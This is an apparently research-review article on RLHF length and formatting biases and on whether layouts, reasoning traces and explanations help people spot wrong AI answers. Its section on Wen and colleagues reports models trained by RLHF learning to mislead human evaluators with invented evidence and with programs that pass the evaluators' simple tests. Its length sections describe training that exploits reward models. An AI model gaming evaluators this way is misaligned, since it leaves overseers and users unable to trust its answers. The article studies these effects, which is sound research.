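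Most of the extra text doesn't seem to make the answers more accurate. The expert reference answers in *Legal Research Bench* average 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's average about 2,320. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with an average of about 990 words, one of the shortest. The longer answers contained section headings, unrequested background, and explanations of undisputed legal points. Capable models may tend to write more, in which case length is evidence of quality, but lengthening an answer wouldn't improve it.

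*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that models often use more words than necessary and that their wordier answers are often less accurate. A rater who has learned from comparing different models that longer answers tend to be better would then be misled when comparing two answers from the same model.

The best length also depends on what the reader wants, which preference datasets often don't record. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* gives the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which could call for a few sentences or several pages. A rater who sees only the request has to guess which length the reader wants. Borisov and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer simple explanations for simple events and accept complex ones when the subject needs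 them, so a uniform preference for longer answers would not reflect what people want.

Researchers could test how much of the preference for longer answers is deserved by showing raters an answer in its original form, with padding, and with useful facts that add the same number of words. Votes for the padded version over the original would measure the undeserved part. The datasets above don't include this comparison.

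### From a small tilt to a long answer

The RLHF optimum that Lamparth and colleagues give also shows how much longer a model's answers become when raters slightly prefer length. In symbols, it is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

π_ref and π* are the probabilities of answer y to question x before and after training, and ∝ means "is proportional to". As before, r is the reward model's score and β is the weight of the penalty on drift.

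Suppose the score is r = quality + b·L, where L is the answer's length, measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average. Suppose also that L is normally distributed under the starting model and independent of quality. Quality then affects every length equally and drops out of the calculation. The distribution of length after training is proportional to

exp(−L²/2) · exp(bL/β) ∝ exp(−(L − b/β)²/2).

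The right-hand side is a normal distribution with the same spread as before, but centred at b/β instead of zero. If b is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the average length rises by two standard deviations. Only about 2% of the starting model's answers were at least as long as the trained model's average answer.

Comparing the reward with the penalty gives the same result. Raising the average length by m standard deviations adds bm to the average reward. The penalty is βm²/2, which is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of drift) for this shift. The first standard deviation adds 0.2 to the reward and 0.05 to the penalty. Each further one adds the same reward but a larger penalty, and the reward minus the penalty is greatest at m = b/β, where the reward has risen by 0.4 and the penalty is 0.2.

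A b of 0.2 is a mild preference for length. Between two equally good answers, one that is a standard deviation longer wins about 55 votes in 100. If all the answers were equally good, the chosen ones would average about 0.2 standard deviations longer than the rejected ones. That is a realistic size, since the HelpSteer3 gaps in the table above are about 0.04 standard deviations for the multilingual subset, 0.11 for general questions and 0.30 for code. The comparison is rough because those gaps include real differences in quality and the standard deviations cover answers to many different questions.

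Length depends only on the ratio of b to β. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce models that write at very different lengths.

Answers can also grow longer without any bias towards length. Suppose better answers tend to be longer, with a correlation of ρ between quality and length, and quality has a standard deviation of s in units of reward. If both are normally distributed, the average length rises by (b + ρs)/β standard deviations of length. With b at zero, s at 1 and ρ at 0.2, the increase is again two standard deviations. A developer who sees answers getting longer during training can't tell from this alone whether the reward model favours length or the model has learned to write more complete answers.

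The calculation assumes that raters keep preferring longer answers, however long they get. Readers eventually tire of long answers, but a reward model can only learn this if its training data include answers that are too long.

### Training runs in which length took over

In 2023 Singhal and colleagues studied how much of RLHF's apparent success came from length. They trained language models with seven billion parameters on three datasets: WebGPT, with human judgments of answers to general questions; Stack, with votes from technical forums; and RLCD, with automatically generated preferences. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

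They then sorted the answers into 20-token bands and compared the average reward before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, improvements among answers of similar length accounted for only 2% of the total gain in reward, and the rest came from writing longer answers. Improvements at similar length accounted for 27% of the gain on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the original answers were already close to the maximum length.

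In a second test, the researchers replaced the reward model with a rule that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. The table shows how often each method's answers beat those of the starting model.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with the usual reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Training with the length rule | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Choosing the longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

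The length rule matched the reward model almost exactly, but word count alone does not seem to have decided the comparisons. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers from the untrained model (bottom row) was longer on average than an answer from the model trained with the length rule, yet won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty on drift kept the trained model from repeating itself, so it had to write more descriptively to reach the target length. Language models simulating human annotators judged all these comparisons, so the results don't establish that people would have been equally satisfied.

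The bias toward length seems to have come mainly from the reward models. On WebGPT, human raters preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The model predicted the raters' choices correctly just 61.5% of the time. Length was apparently easier to learn than whatever else influenced the raters.

Wang and colleagues found even larger growth in a much stronger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. They trained one version with a reward model fitted to the general, science and code votes, and another with one fitted to the multilingual votes. The table gives the average answer length, in characters, on three sets of test questions.

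| Test questions | Before training | After training, English reward model | After training, multilingual reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench | 1,828 | 6,920 | 1,830 |
| Arena Hard | 3,020 | 10,203 | 2,946 |
| WildBench | 3,790 | 13,133 | 3,607 |

In the English votes, chosen answers were 9% to 19% longer than rejected ones. After training on those votes, answers more than tripled in length. On Arena Hard, the average answer was nearly seven standard deviations longer than the average in the preference data, so the reward model was scoring answers far longer than those it had learned from. Wang and colleagues explain that the reward model had learned to score longer answers higher, and training exploited this.

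A separate test confirmed that length strongly affected the English reward model's scores. The model scored a concise correct answer above a concise wrong one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. For the multilingual reward model, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The two datasets differ in more than their length gaps, so the gaps may not be the only cause of the difference between the models.

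The longer answers also scored better. The English reward model raised the Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 87.0, while the multilingual one raised it to 69.8. But AI judges score such benchmarks and may also favour longer answers, so it's unclear how much of the gain reflects better answers.

One example shows why the additional text is hard to value. A user asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music with letters. The original model wrote a tune and explained it briefly. The version trained with the English reward model added a guide to the notation, a list of software and tips on composing. Wang and colleagues suggest that such an answer would be most useful to a beginner. However, the answer describes the final note as a whole note when its own settings make it a half note, and a beginner is the reader least likely to notice the error.

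### More convincing when wrong

The length experiments show that training can produce answers that a reward model or an AI judge prefers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether RLHF also makes people accept more wrong answers.

The researchers compared the same model before and after RLHF, using 250 questions each for question answering and programming. For question answering, they recruited 35 experienced readers through the freelancing site Upwork. Each reader had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, and could see a model's choice and its argument. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Correct judgments were paid more.

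They trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model built from human judgments of similar arguments and once with one built from general votes on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments for programming, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, which resembled how the students checked programs.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgments, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
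|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more accurate after training, but people approved more of them. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers calculated the false acceptance rate only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

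The approval and error figures also indicate that people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient. If the share of correct answers had stayed exactly the same, half the sum of the changes in approval and error would give the increase in wrong answers accepted, as a share of all answers. Half the difference would give the increase in correct answers accepted. For programming, people accepted wrong programs more often, by about 14 percentage points, while their acceptance of correct programs hardly changed. For questions, wrong acceptances rose by about 8 points with the Chatbot Arena reward and 11 with the other, while correct acceptances rose by about 1 point with the first and fell by about 5 with the second. A more lenient threshold would have raised both wrong and correct acceptances.

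Length may have contributed, but Wen and colleagues did not isolate its effect. After training, the question-answering model supported wrong choices with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones passed the students' own tests more often. A longer argument could also leave readers less of their three minutes to check the passage, though they took the full time both before and after the model's training.

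RLHF does not always have this effect. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

### Do current models still grow longer?

Training with a reward model can still make answers much longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a recent open model, with its reasoning mode off. They used GRPO, a common method that generates several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Answers on the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark doubled in length, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A variant that reduced the reward for longer answers kept them at 1,178 tokens and still raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, so most of the improvement did not require longer answers.

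Reward models no longer all favour longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests them on school mathematics questions, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a correct answer expanded to an average of 477 words. An older reward model favours the expanded answers. Several newer ones are worse at recognising the correct answer when it is wordy, which is also an error, since the added words don't make it wrong. Developers may have overcorrected for length, a risk the paper notes in earlier work.

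Commercial chatbots remain wordy when a short answer would do. Borisov and colleagues gave 76 models 304 prompts, such as requests for a country's capital or a one-line command, and counted the characters each model wrote beyond a reference answer containing the minimum a user needs. Newer models tended to write slightly more, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21, and models of similar age differed widely. The least wordy was GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest. Because the reference answers already contain what a user needs, the extra text is hard to defend as useful information.

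On other tasks the increase has been much faster. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that output length was growing about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models. Raters' preferences can't fully explain this growth, because reasoning models generate more text partly to solve harder problems.

For most commercial models, outsiders can't determine how much of the answers' length comes from human votes. They would need the preference data and answers from the same model before and after training on that data, as Wang and colleagues provided for Llama 3.3.

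## Do step-by-step layout and formatting help raters check an answer?

Longer answers often have more headings, bold phrases and numbered steps. Unlike extra words, this formatting could help a rater by showing where one step of an argument ends and the next begins. It could also just make an answer look more careful.

### Formatting in preference votes

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted how often formatting appeared in the answers that people preferred and rejected in 49,865 Chatbot Arena votes. The study first appeared in 2024, so the votes were on models from that period. Lists appeared in 38.8% of preferred answers and 31.7% of rejected ones, and bold type in 7.6% and 4.5%, respectively. So answers with lists won 55% of the time, and answers with bold type won 63% of the time.

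As with the length gaps, these counts don't show why voters preferred some answers. The preferred answers were also longer, averaging 192 words against 160, and a longer answer has more material to put in a list. Arena, which runs the site, now adjusts for length and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists when it separates style from substance in its rankings.

Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of formatting on reward models. For each type of formatting, they collected 200 answers that used it, removed it from a copy of each, and had several models compare the two versions. A model unaffected by formatting would favour each version about half the time. FsfairX, an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, favoured the bold version 95.5% of the time and the version with a list 68.5% of the time. ArmoRM, which scores several aspects of quality separately, was almost neutral about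 lists (50.5%) but favoured bold type 98% of the time. GPT-4 also favoured both when used as a judge. The test did not include people, so it doesn't measure how much bold type alone sways a human rater.

A reward model can learn to prefer lists or bold type from very little data. Zhang and colleagues took UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4, and removed every pair that contained a list. A reward model trained on the rest favoured lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected one was the same answer without it. Adding 0.14% of such pairs raised the preference for lists to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold type, adding 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%. The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the removal, so 0.7% is about 500 pairs at most.

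The added pairs were unusually informative because the two answers differed only in formatting. Ordinary votes mix formatting with many other differences, so a reward model would learn much less about lists from 500 of them. Still, a small group of raters who consistently reward tidy layout could have a large effect on the model.

When Zhang and colleagues trained language models with these reward models, the language models used more bold type and lists. The increase was larger when the reward model scored the language model's new answers throughout training than when it scored one fixed batch at the start.

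### The same problem in six layouts

A preference for structure would do little harm if structure also helped people check answers. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) measured preference for structure and its effect on checking in the same 50 people.

GPT-5 solved each problem in six ways. For the *bare answer*, the prompt asked the question without requesting any working. For the *plain chain*, the prompt also said to think step by step. For the *voted chains*, GPT-5 solved the problem several times, and participants saw the most common answer with a score for how far the attempts agreed. For the *plan*, it set out an approach and then carried it out. For the *subproblems*, it split the question into smaller ones and answered them in order. For the *template*, it started from a general method for that type of problem and applied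 it.

The problems came from three benchmarks: GSM8K (school arithmetic), HotPotQA (questions that require facts from several passages) and BBH (logical and symbolic puzzles). From 140 candidates, Lim and colleagues kept 27 problems, nine per benchmark, on which all six methods reached the right answer. This prevented a layout from looking better just because it had led the model to better answers. The solutions were short, averaging 3.8 steps.

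For the error task, they used nine of the problems and produced 42 solutions, each with one planted error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. Each participant saw one problem in all six layouts, in random order, and only some versions contained an error. Participants could pick the faulty step, answer "no error", or say that they could not determine it. The last response counted as flagging an error.

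| Layout | Chosen as most helpful (of 50) | Planted errors flagged | Right step, among those who picked one | Correct solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 3 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60%) | 3 of 24 (13%) |
| Plain chain | 11 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 26 (8%) |
| Voted chains | 0 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73%) | 13 of 104 (13%) |
| Plan | 13 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
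| Subproblems | 11 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Template | 7 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52%) | 4 of 23 (17%) |

The remaining five participants saw no difference in helpfulness.

Participants flagged over 90% of the planted errors in every layout, but how often they could locate the error depended on the layout. Among those who picked a step, 95% found the right one in the plain chain and 57% in the plan. Among everyone who saw a planted error, including those who missed it or couldn't place it, 21 of 24 found the faulty step in the plain chain and 12 of 24 in the plan. Participants also understood the errors in plans less well. Of the 12 who found the faulty step in a plan, none chose the right description of the error from a list, compared with 10 of 21 for the plain chain.

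Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and subproblems but check answers better with a plain chain. The evidence for the preference is mixed. Plans beat the plain chain by only 13 votes to 11 as the most helpful layout overall. The gap was much wider when participants chose the layout that made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, with 16 votes for plans, 15 for subproblems and four for the plain chain. But 21 said the plain chain made the solution clearest, and 16 said it made errors easiest to detect. Only five picked plans as the best layout for seeing where the reasoning went wrong, so participants seem to have partly recognised that plans make checking harder.

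The difference in false alarms is too small to interpret. Participants flagged five of 26 correct plans and two of 26 correct plain chains, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 40% of the time. Sensitivity (d′) was about 2.6 for plans and 2.8 for plain chains, which is practically the same with so few judgments. Acceptance bias was about +0.43 for plans and −0.02 for plain chains. If anything, participants were more suspicious of plans, the opposite of what we would expect if an elaborate layout simply persuaded people that an answer was right.

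In a separate task, participants said whether they would verify the reasoning before using it in a real decision, from 1 (definitely) to 5 (would not). The average was 2.64 for plans and 2.44 for plain chains, a small difference given that individual answers typically varied by about 1.4 points. The bare answer averaged 1.84, so people were most inclined to check when they saw the least working. Lim and colleagues warn that the preferred layouts combine high trust with little willingness to verify. Yet participants said they would rely on the plain chain slightly more than on the plan (4.04 versus 3.88 out of 5, on average).

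### How far the experiment reaches

The difference in finding the faulty step is the most solid result. A standard test for small counts gives a p-value of about 0.004, but it assumes that all judgments are independent and does not correct for the other possible comparisons between layouts.

The small number of planted errors is a bigger concern than the number of participants. Lim and colleagues planted errors in solutions to only six problems, so each layout (plan or plain chain) had six faulty solutions, and about four people saw each one. Three plans with unusually obscure errors could account for all nine cases in which participants marked the wrong location. Repeating the study with more problems would be more informative than repeating it with more people on the same six.

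Coverage of the benchmarks was also uneven. On HotPotQA, only the subproblem and template layouts contained planted errors, because a fact within the solution could be changed cleanly in these formats. The results for these two layouts therefore come partly from a different kind of question. The comparison between plans and plain chains is not affected, since neither had planted errors on HotPotQA.

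Participants had another advantage that raters usually lack. They saw the same problem six times, with some versions correct, so they could notice when versions disagreed. This may be why they flagged nearly every error. Random ordering spreads this advantage across the layouts, but the repetition may still have hidden differences in detection between layouts that would appear if each person saw only one version.

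Each version also came from a different prompt, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length, wording and detail, as well as layout, may have contributed to the results. The participants were students from courses taught by the lead investigator, and all the solutions came from one model. Real errors may also be harder to find than planted ones, because a model that makes a mistake early often bases the rest of its solution on it.

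### Why structure might hide an error

The amount of structure doesn't explain the results on its own. Subproblems are at least as structured as plans, but 90% of the readers who picked a step in the subproblem layout picked the right one. One possible explanation, which Lim and colleagues did not test, is that plans and templates separate the method from the working. A false premise may appear in the plan and again when the model carries it out, so the reader has to decide which one is the error. In the subproblem layout, each small question sits next to its answer, so a reader can check the two together.

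Marking the parts of an argument also doesn't show readers which parts matter. In another task, participants named the step most important for reaching the answer. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, they scored 0.30 for the plain chain, 0.26 for plans, 0.19 for subproblems and 0.11 for templates. A rater with limited time may therefore check the wrong step, even in a neatly divided solution.

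Structure can also encourage readers to skip the detail. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that divides a long reasoning trace into phases, each with a summary that the reader can open to see the original text. When four experts tried early versions, all of them started with the summaries and opened only selected parts. One said, "I would just not click the other small boxes." Reading this way is an efficient way to learn what a model did, but the reader misses any error in a box that stays closed. In the main study, 18 people understood the model's reasoning more accurately and with less perceived effort when they used the finished tool than when they read the raw text, but the study didn't test whether they found mistakes.

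Highlighting has a similar problem. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, had models mark the facts in a question and use matching colours wherever the answer relied on them. People working under a time limit took 47 seconds on average to check highlighted answers and 62 seconds to check answers without highlights. Highlights made them better at recognising correct answers, but they also tended to accept more wrong ones. Overall accuracy improved, but this pattern is what we would expect from a cue that makes people more willing to accept answers. A coloured number shows that the model used a fact from the question, and readers can easily mistake that for evidence that it used the fact properly.

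Readers may also assume that unhighlighted text is sound. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a tool that highlights possible fallacies in online text, and one participant raised this concern. That is a single remark, but readers could also trust a doubtful assumption that an AI answer leaves in ordinary type while putting its main points in bold.

### The case for checking one step at a time

Numbered steps may help raters by splitting a large task into several small ones. A person who can't solve a problem may still be able to check that one line follows from the line before. Numbered steps also let the rater report exactly where an answer fails. Users seem to want explanations laid out this way. In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), participants expected explanations in steps and said they used them mainly to audit answers.

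*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that layout can help. It analyses results from 125 undergraduates, each of whom checked ten solutions to school arithmetic problems in one of four layouts. The researchers broke every solution into labelled facts, steps and calculations and built all four layouts from these, so the reasoning varied much less between layouts than it would have with a separate prompt for each.

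The plain version showed the solution in paragraphs. The other three were interactive and showed it as highlighted steps, lines of simple code, or a graph whose arrows showed how each quantity led to the next.

| Layout | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step found | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
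| Lines of code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive layouts significantly improved both measures of accuracy. Checking time did not differ significantly between individual layouts, so the improvement did not come from longer checking.

However, the first column is a poor measure of how well participants could tell right solutions from wrong ones, because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A participant who rejected everything would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any layout. The interactive layouts may have improved this ability or just made people more suspicious. With only one correct solution per participant, the experiment can hardly distinguish between the two. Zhou and colleagues explain that a balanced set covering all nine types of error would have needed 18 solutions, which they thought would tire participants.

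The second column is more convincing. The solutions had four to seven steps, so someone who suspected an error and guessed its location would be right at most a quarter of the time. The rise from 66% to 79–85% suggests that the interactive layouts helped people follow the working.

The gain can't be attributed to numbered steps alone, because the interactive versions also kept the question in view, added a short summary of its key quantities, and gave each quantity a consistent colour. Two also showed one step at a time. Any of these features might have produced most of the gain. The summary is also new content, even if it only repeats what the question says. To isolate the effect of layout, researchers would need to show identical sentences as a paragraph and as a numbered list, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Neither this experiment nor the one by Lim and colleagues does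 that.

The two experiments conflict less than their main results suggest. Zhou and colleagues kept the order of reasoning and made it easier to trace each number back to the question. Lim and colleagues changed how the model organised the reasoning, and the plain chain that did best in their experiment was already a sequence of steps. Both results fit the idea that layout helps when it lets a reader check each step against what came before, and can hinder checking when it adds a separate account of the method. Neither experiment tested participants on the long reasoning traces that current models produce, where a good layout could help more and readers could be more tempted to skim.

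Checking line by line also works better for a wrong sum, which is visible in a single line, than for a missing step or a solution that answers the wrong question, in which every line can be correct. Zhou and colleagues included missing steps among their nine types of error, but Lim and colleagues planted only wrong calculations and false premises, which a plain chain should expose well. A plan might be more useful when the whole approach is wrong, because the reader can compare the stated approach with the question before reading the working.

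## Does showing the model's reasoning help people catch wrong answers?

The reasoning written by reasoning models is much longer than the short solutions in the layout experiments, and many products show users some of it. Users can check it for mistakes, but it may also reassure those who don't find any.

### Exam problems that readers couldn't solve

Palod and colleagues tested both possibilities with the physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the engineering entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates online and randomly assigned 25 to each of five conditions. Everyone saw the problem and an answer from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that reveals its full trace. One group saw only that. Each of the other groups also saw one of the following:

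- the full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace in under 250 words
- a one-sided explanation, in which a second model argued that the answer was correct
- a two-sided explanation, in which the second model gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect

Each participant judged eight answers, four of which were wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random for each person. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment, so someone who accepted every answer would have got half the possible bonus.

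The table gives the published acceptance rates, with discrimination (d′) and acceptance bias (c) calculated from them.

| What readers saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
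| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted about 15 percentage points more of the correct answers when they saw the full trace than when they saw the answer alone, and no more of the wrong ones. They could barely tell right from wrong with the answer alone and did somewhat better with the trace. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. That conclusion doesn't fit their figures for the full trace.

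The trace seems to have helped readers tell correct answers from wrong ones, but also made them more willing to accept answers in general. If it had improved only their discrimination and left their acceptance bias at −0.18, they would have accepted about 68% of the correct answers and 46% of the wrong ones. They accepted 54% of the wrong ones, which a greater readiness to say "correct" would explain.

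The two-sided explanation produced almost exactly those hypothetical rates. Its readers told right answers from wrong ones about as well as readers of the trace did. The main difference was that they were harder to convince. People accepted more correct answers and rejected more wrong ones with either the two-sided explanation or the summary than with the answer alone, though the margins were smaller with the summary. Palod and colleagues, however, describe the two-sided explanation as the only condition with both improvements.

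These differences are uncertain. Each condition had only about 100 judgments of correct answers and 100 of wrong ones. If the judgments were independent, the trace's gain in d′ would be about 1.6 standard errors, a gap that would arise by chance roughly one time in nine, and the two-sided explanation's gain would be about 1.5 standard errors. The trace's shift in acceptance bias is no more certain. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person made eight judgments and half of all judgments concerned the same four problems. Even with independent judgments, a repeat would need about 75 people per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a gain in d′ as large as the trace's.

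Whether the trace or the two-sided explanation is more useful depends on how often the model is wrong. Readers of each were right 60.4% of the time in the experiment, where half the answers were wrong. If the same acceptance rates held for a model that was wrong one time in ten, readers of the trace would be right 72% of the time and readers of the two-sided explanation 66%. But readers of the two-sided explanation would accept fewer wrong answers, which matters more when a wrong answer would do serious harm. Both groups' judgments were still weak, since someone who accepted every answer from that model would be right 90% of the time.

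The arguments against an answer did not necessarily identify real problems. In one published example, the model had solved an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer was that someone might misapply a symmetry rule or forget a factor of one half. Such warnings could apply to almost any solution, so they may work mainly by making readers more cautious. The two-sided explanation could also be twice as long as the one-sided one, because the prompt allowed 250 words for each side.

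### Who benefits from a trace

Before seeing the model's answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem, might solve it given more time, or could not solve it. The next table shows how often each group judged the answer correctly.

| What readers saw | Knew the solution | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Full trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
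| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who could not solve a problem did no better than guessing when they saw only the answer. They were most accurate with the full trace, but only slightly more so than with the summary or the two-sided explanation. People who said they knew the solution did best with no explanation. Some of these groups were very small, however. Palod and colleagues don't report the group sizes, but an accuracy of 61.5% is consistent with eight correct judgments out of 13.

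After each judgment, participants also said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 57% of the traces and 83% of the one-sided explanations, even though the second model wrote the explanations without seeing the traces.

Readers of the trace accepted 87% of answers when they called the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't. The published percentages imply that the model was right in 62 of the 113 cases where readers found the trace helpful (55%) and in 38 of the other 87 (44%). Finding the trace helpful was therefore only a weak sign that the answer was correct, but readers seem to have treated it as a strong one. Having just rejected an answer may also have made readers less willing to call its trace helpful, which could explain part of the gap in acceptance rates.

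### A larger experiment with the opposite result

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 559 participants in which seeing the AI's full reasoning trace made people less accurate. Participants answered ten logic questions in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right on five. One group saw only the AI's answers, another saw a summary of the reasoning with each answer, and a third saw the full trace first and had to press a button to reveal the answer.

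| What participants saw | Questions answered correctly (of 10) | Own estimate (of 10) | Trust in the AI (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Summary | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
| Full trace | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

The full-trace group scored only slightly above 5, the score someone would get by copying every answer. In written comments, 35% of this group described using the AI as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of the summary group. About a tenth found the trace a burden, and one participant asked the model to "dumb it down". After reading the AI's reasoning, participants rated their confidence in its answers at an average of 78 out of 100 with full traces and 77 with summaries, although half the answers were wrong.

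The lower score may not be due to the trace itself. The full traces came from gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, while GPT-5 produced the answers and summaries for the other groups. Fernandes and colleagues chose questions on which the two models performed equally well, but GPT-5 may have written more clearly. Hiding the answer behind a button also changed the task. The comparison between summaries and answers alone is cleaner, because both came from GPT-5. Summaries raised trust but not scores, as would be expected if they persuaded people without informing them.

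The two experiments may conflict because their participants differed in how well they could solve the questions themselves. LSAT questions need no specialist knowledge, so many people can work them out. Those people resemble the participants in the exam study who said they knew the solution, and who also did worse with the full trace than with the answer alone. A trace might help people who can't solve a question and distract those who can, though neither experiment was designed to test this.

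### Flaws that readers miss

A reasoning trace is most useful for catching errors if readers notice where it goes wrong. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in some AI explanations of moral judgments and asked 800 people whether the reasoning contained an error. Each person saw one scenario with an image, the AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its step-by-step reasoning. The flawed explanations left out a necessary step, contradicted themselves, or added a detail that was not in the scenario.

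Participants flagged an error in 69% of explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 16% of sound explanations. These rates give a d′ of about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.7 for missing steps. Participants in the layout experiment by Lim and colleagues did better, but they could compare several versions of each solution.

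When a step is missing, every line can still look correct, and some readers may have thought the step too obvious to state. Missing steps were the most common flaw in ordinary explanations from the six models that Park and colleagues examined, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of explanations. AI judges tend to overlook missing steps too.

People who missed a flaw rated their trust in the AI at 3.12 out of 7 on average, almost as high as the 3.23 average among people who had read a sound explanation. People who spotted the flaw averaged 1.99. Spotting a flaw probably lowers trust, but people who already distrust AI may also look harder for flaws. Because everyone saw an explanation, the experiment can't show whether people would have judged the verdicts better without one.

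### Displayed certainty and doubt

Park and colleagues also varied how confident the reasoning sounded, using words such as "perhaps" in some versions and "definitely" in others. Participants flagged an error in 50% of the hedged explanations, 47% of the neutral ones and 41% of the confident ones. Their trust in the AI hardly changed.

The flagging rates for the different tones seem to include the sound explanations, since they are close to the average of about 48% across all four types of explanation. The average for the three flawed types alone was 58%. So confident wording may have made people less likely to report errors in general, without making them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning.

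*Seeing the Reasoning* tested a simpler sign of certainty, a closing sentence that expressed confidence in the AI's reasoning or doubt about it. Sixty-eight participants each checked six factual claims using an AI's answer and reasoning. They accepted 96% of the answers with the confident sentence, 91% with neither sentence and 84% with the doubtful one. Each sentence appeared equally often after sound and flawed reasoning, so it gave no information about whether the reasoning was sound.

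The quality of the reasoning mattered about as much. Participants accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning of similar length. In the published example, both versions correctly conclude that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed one places the city in California. A reader who noticed that error and rejected the answer would be rejecting a correct answer. The experiment therefore shows that a statement of confidence changes how much people rely on answers, but not that it makes them accept more wrong ones.

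Stated certainty can still be useful when it matches the model's internal confidence, as the reanalysis by Steyvers and colleagues suggests.

Traces can also signal doubt without stating a level of confidence, as when a model writes "But wait" and returns to a step it has already completed. In the study of the ReTrace tool, Felder and colleagues report that repeated self-checks and hesitations made some of their 18 participants more doubtful, while most of the others said they trusted the model more because they understood its reasoning better.

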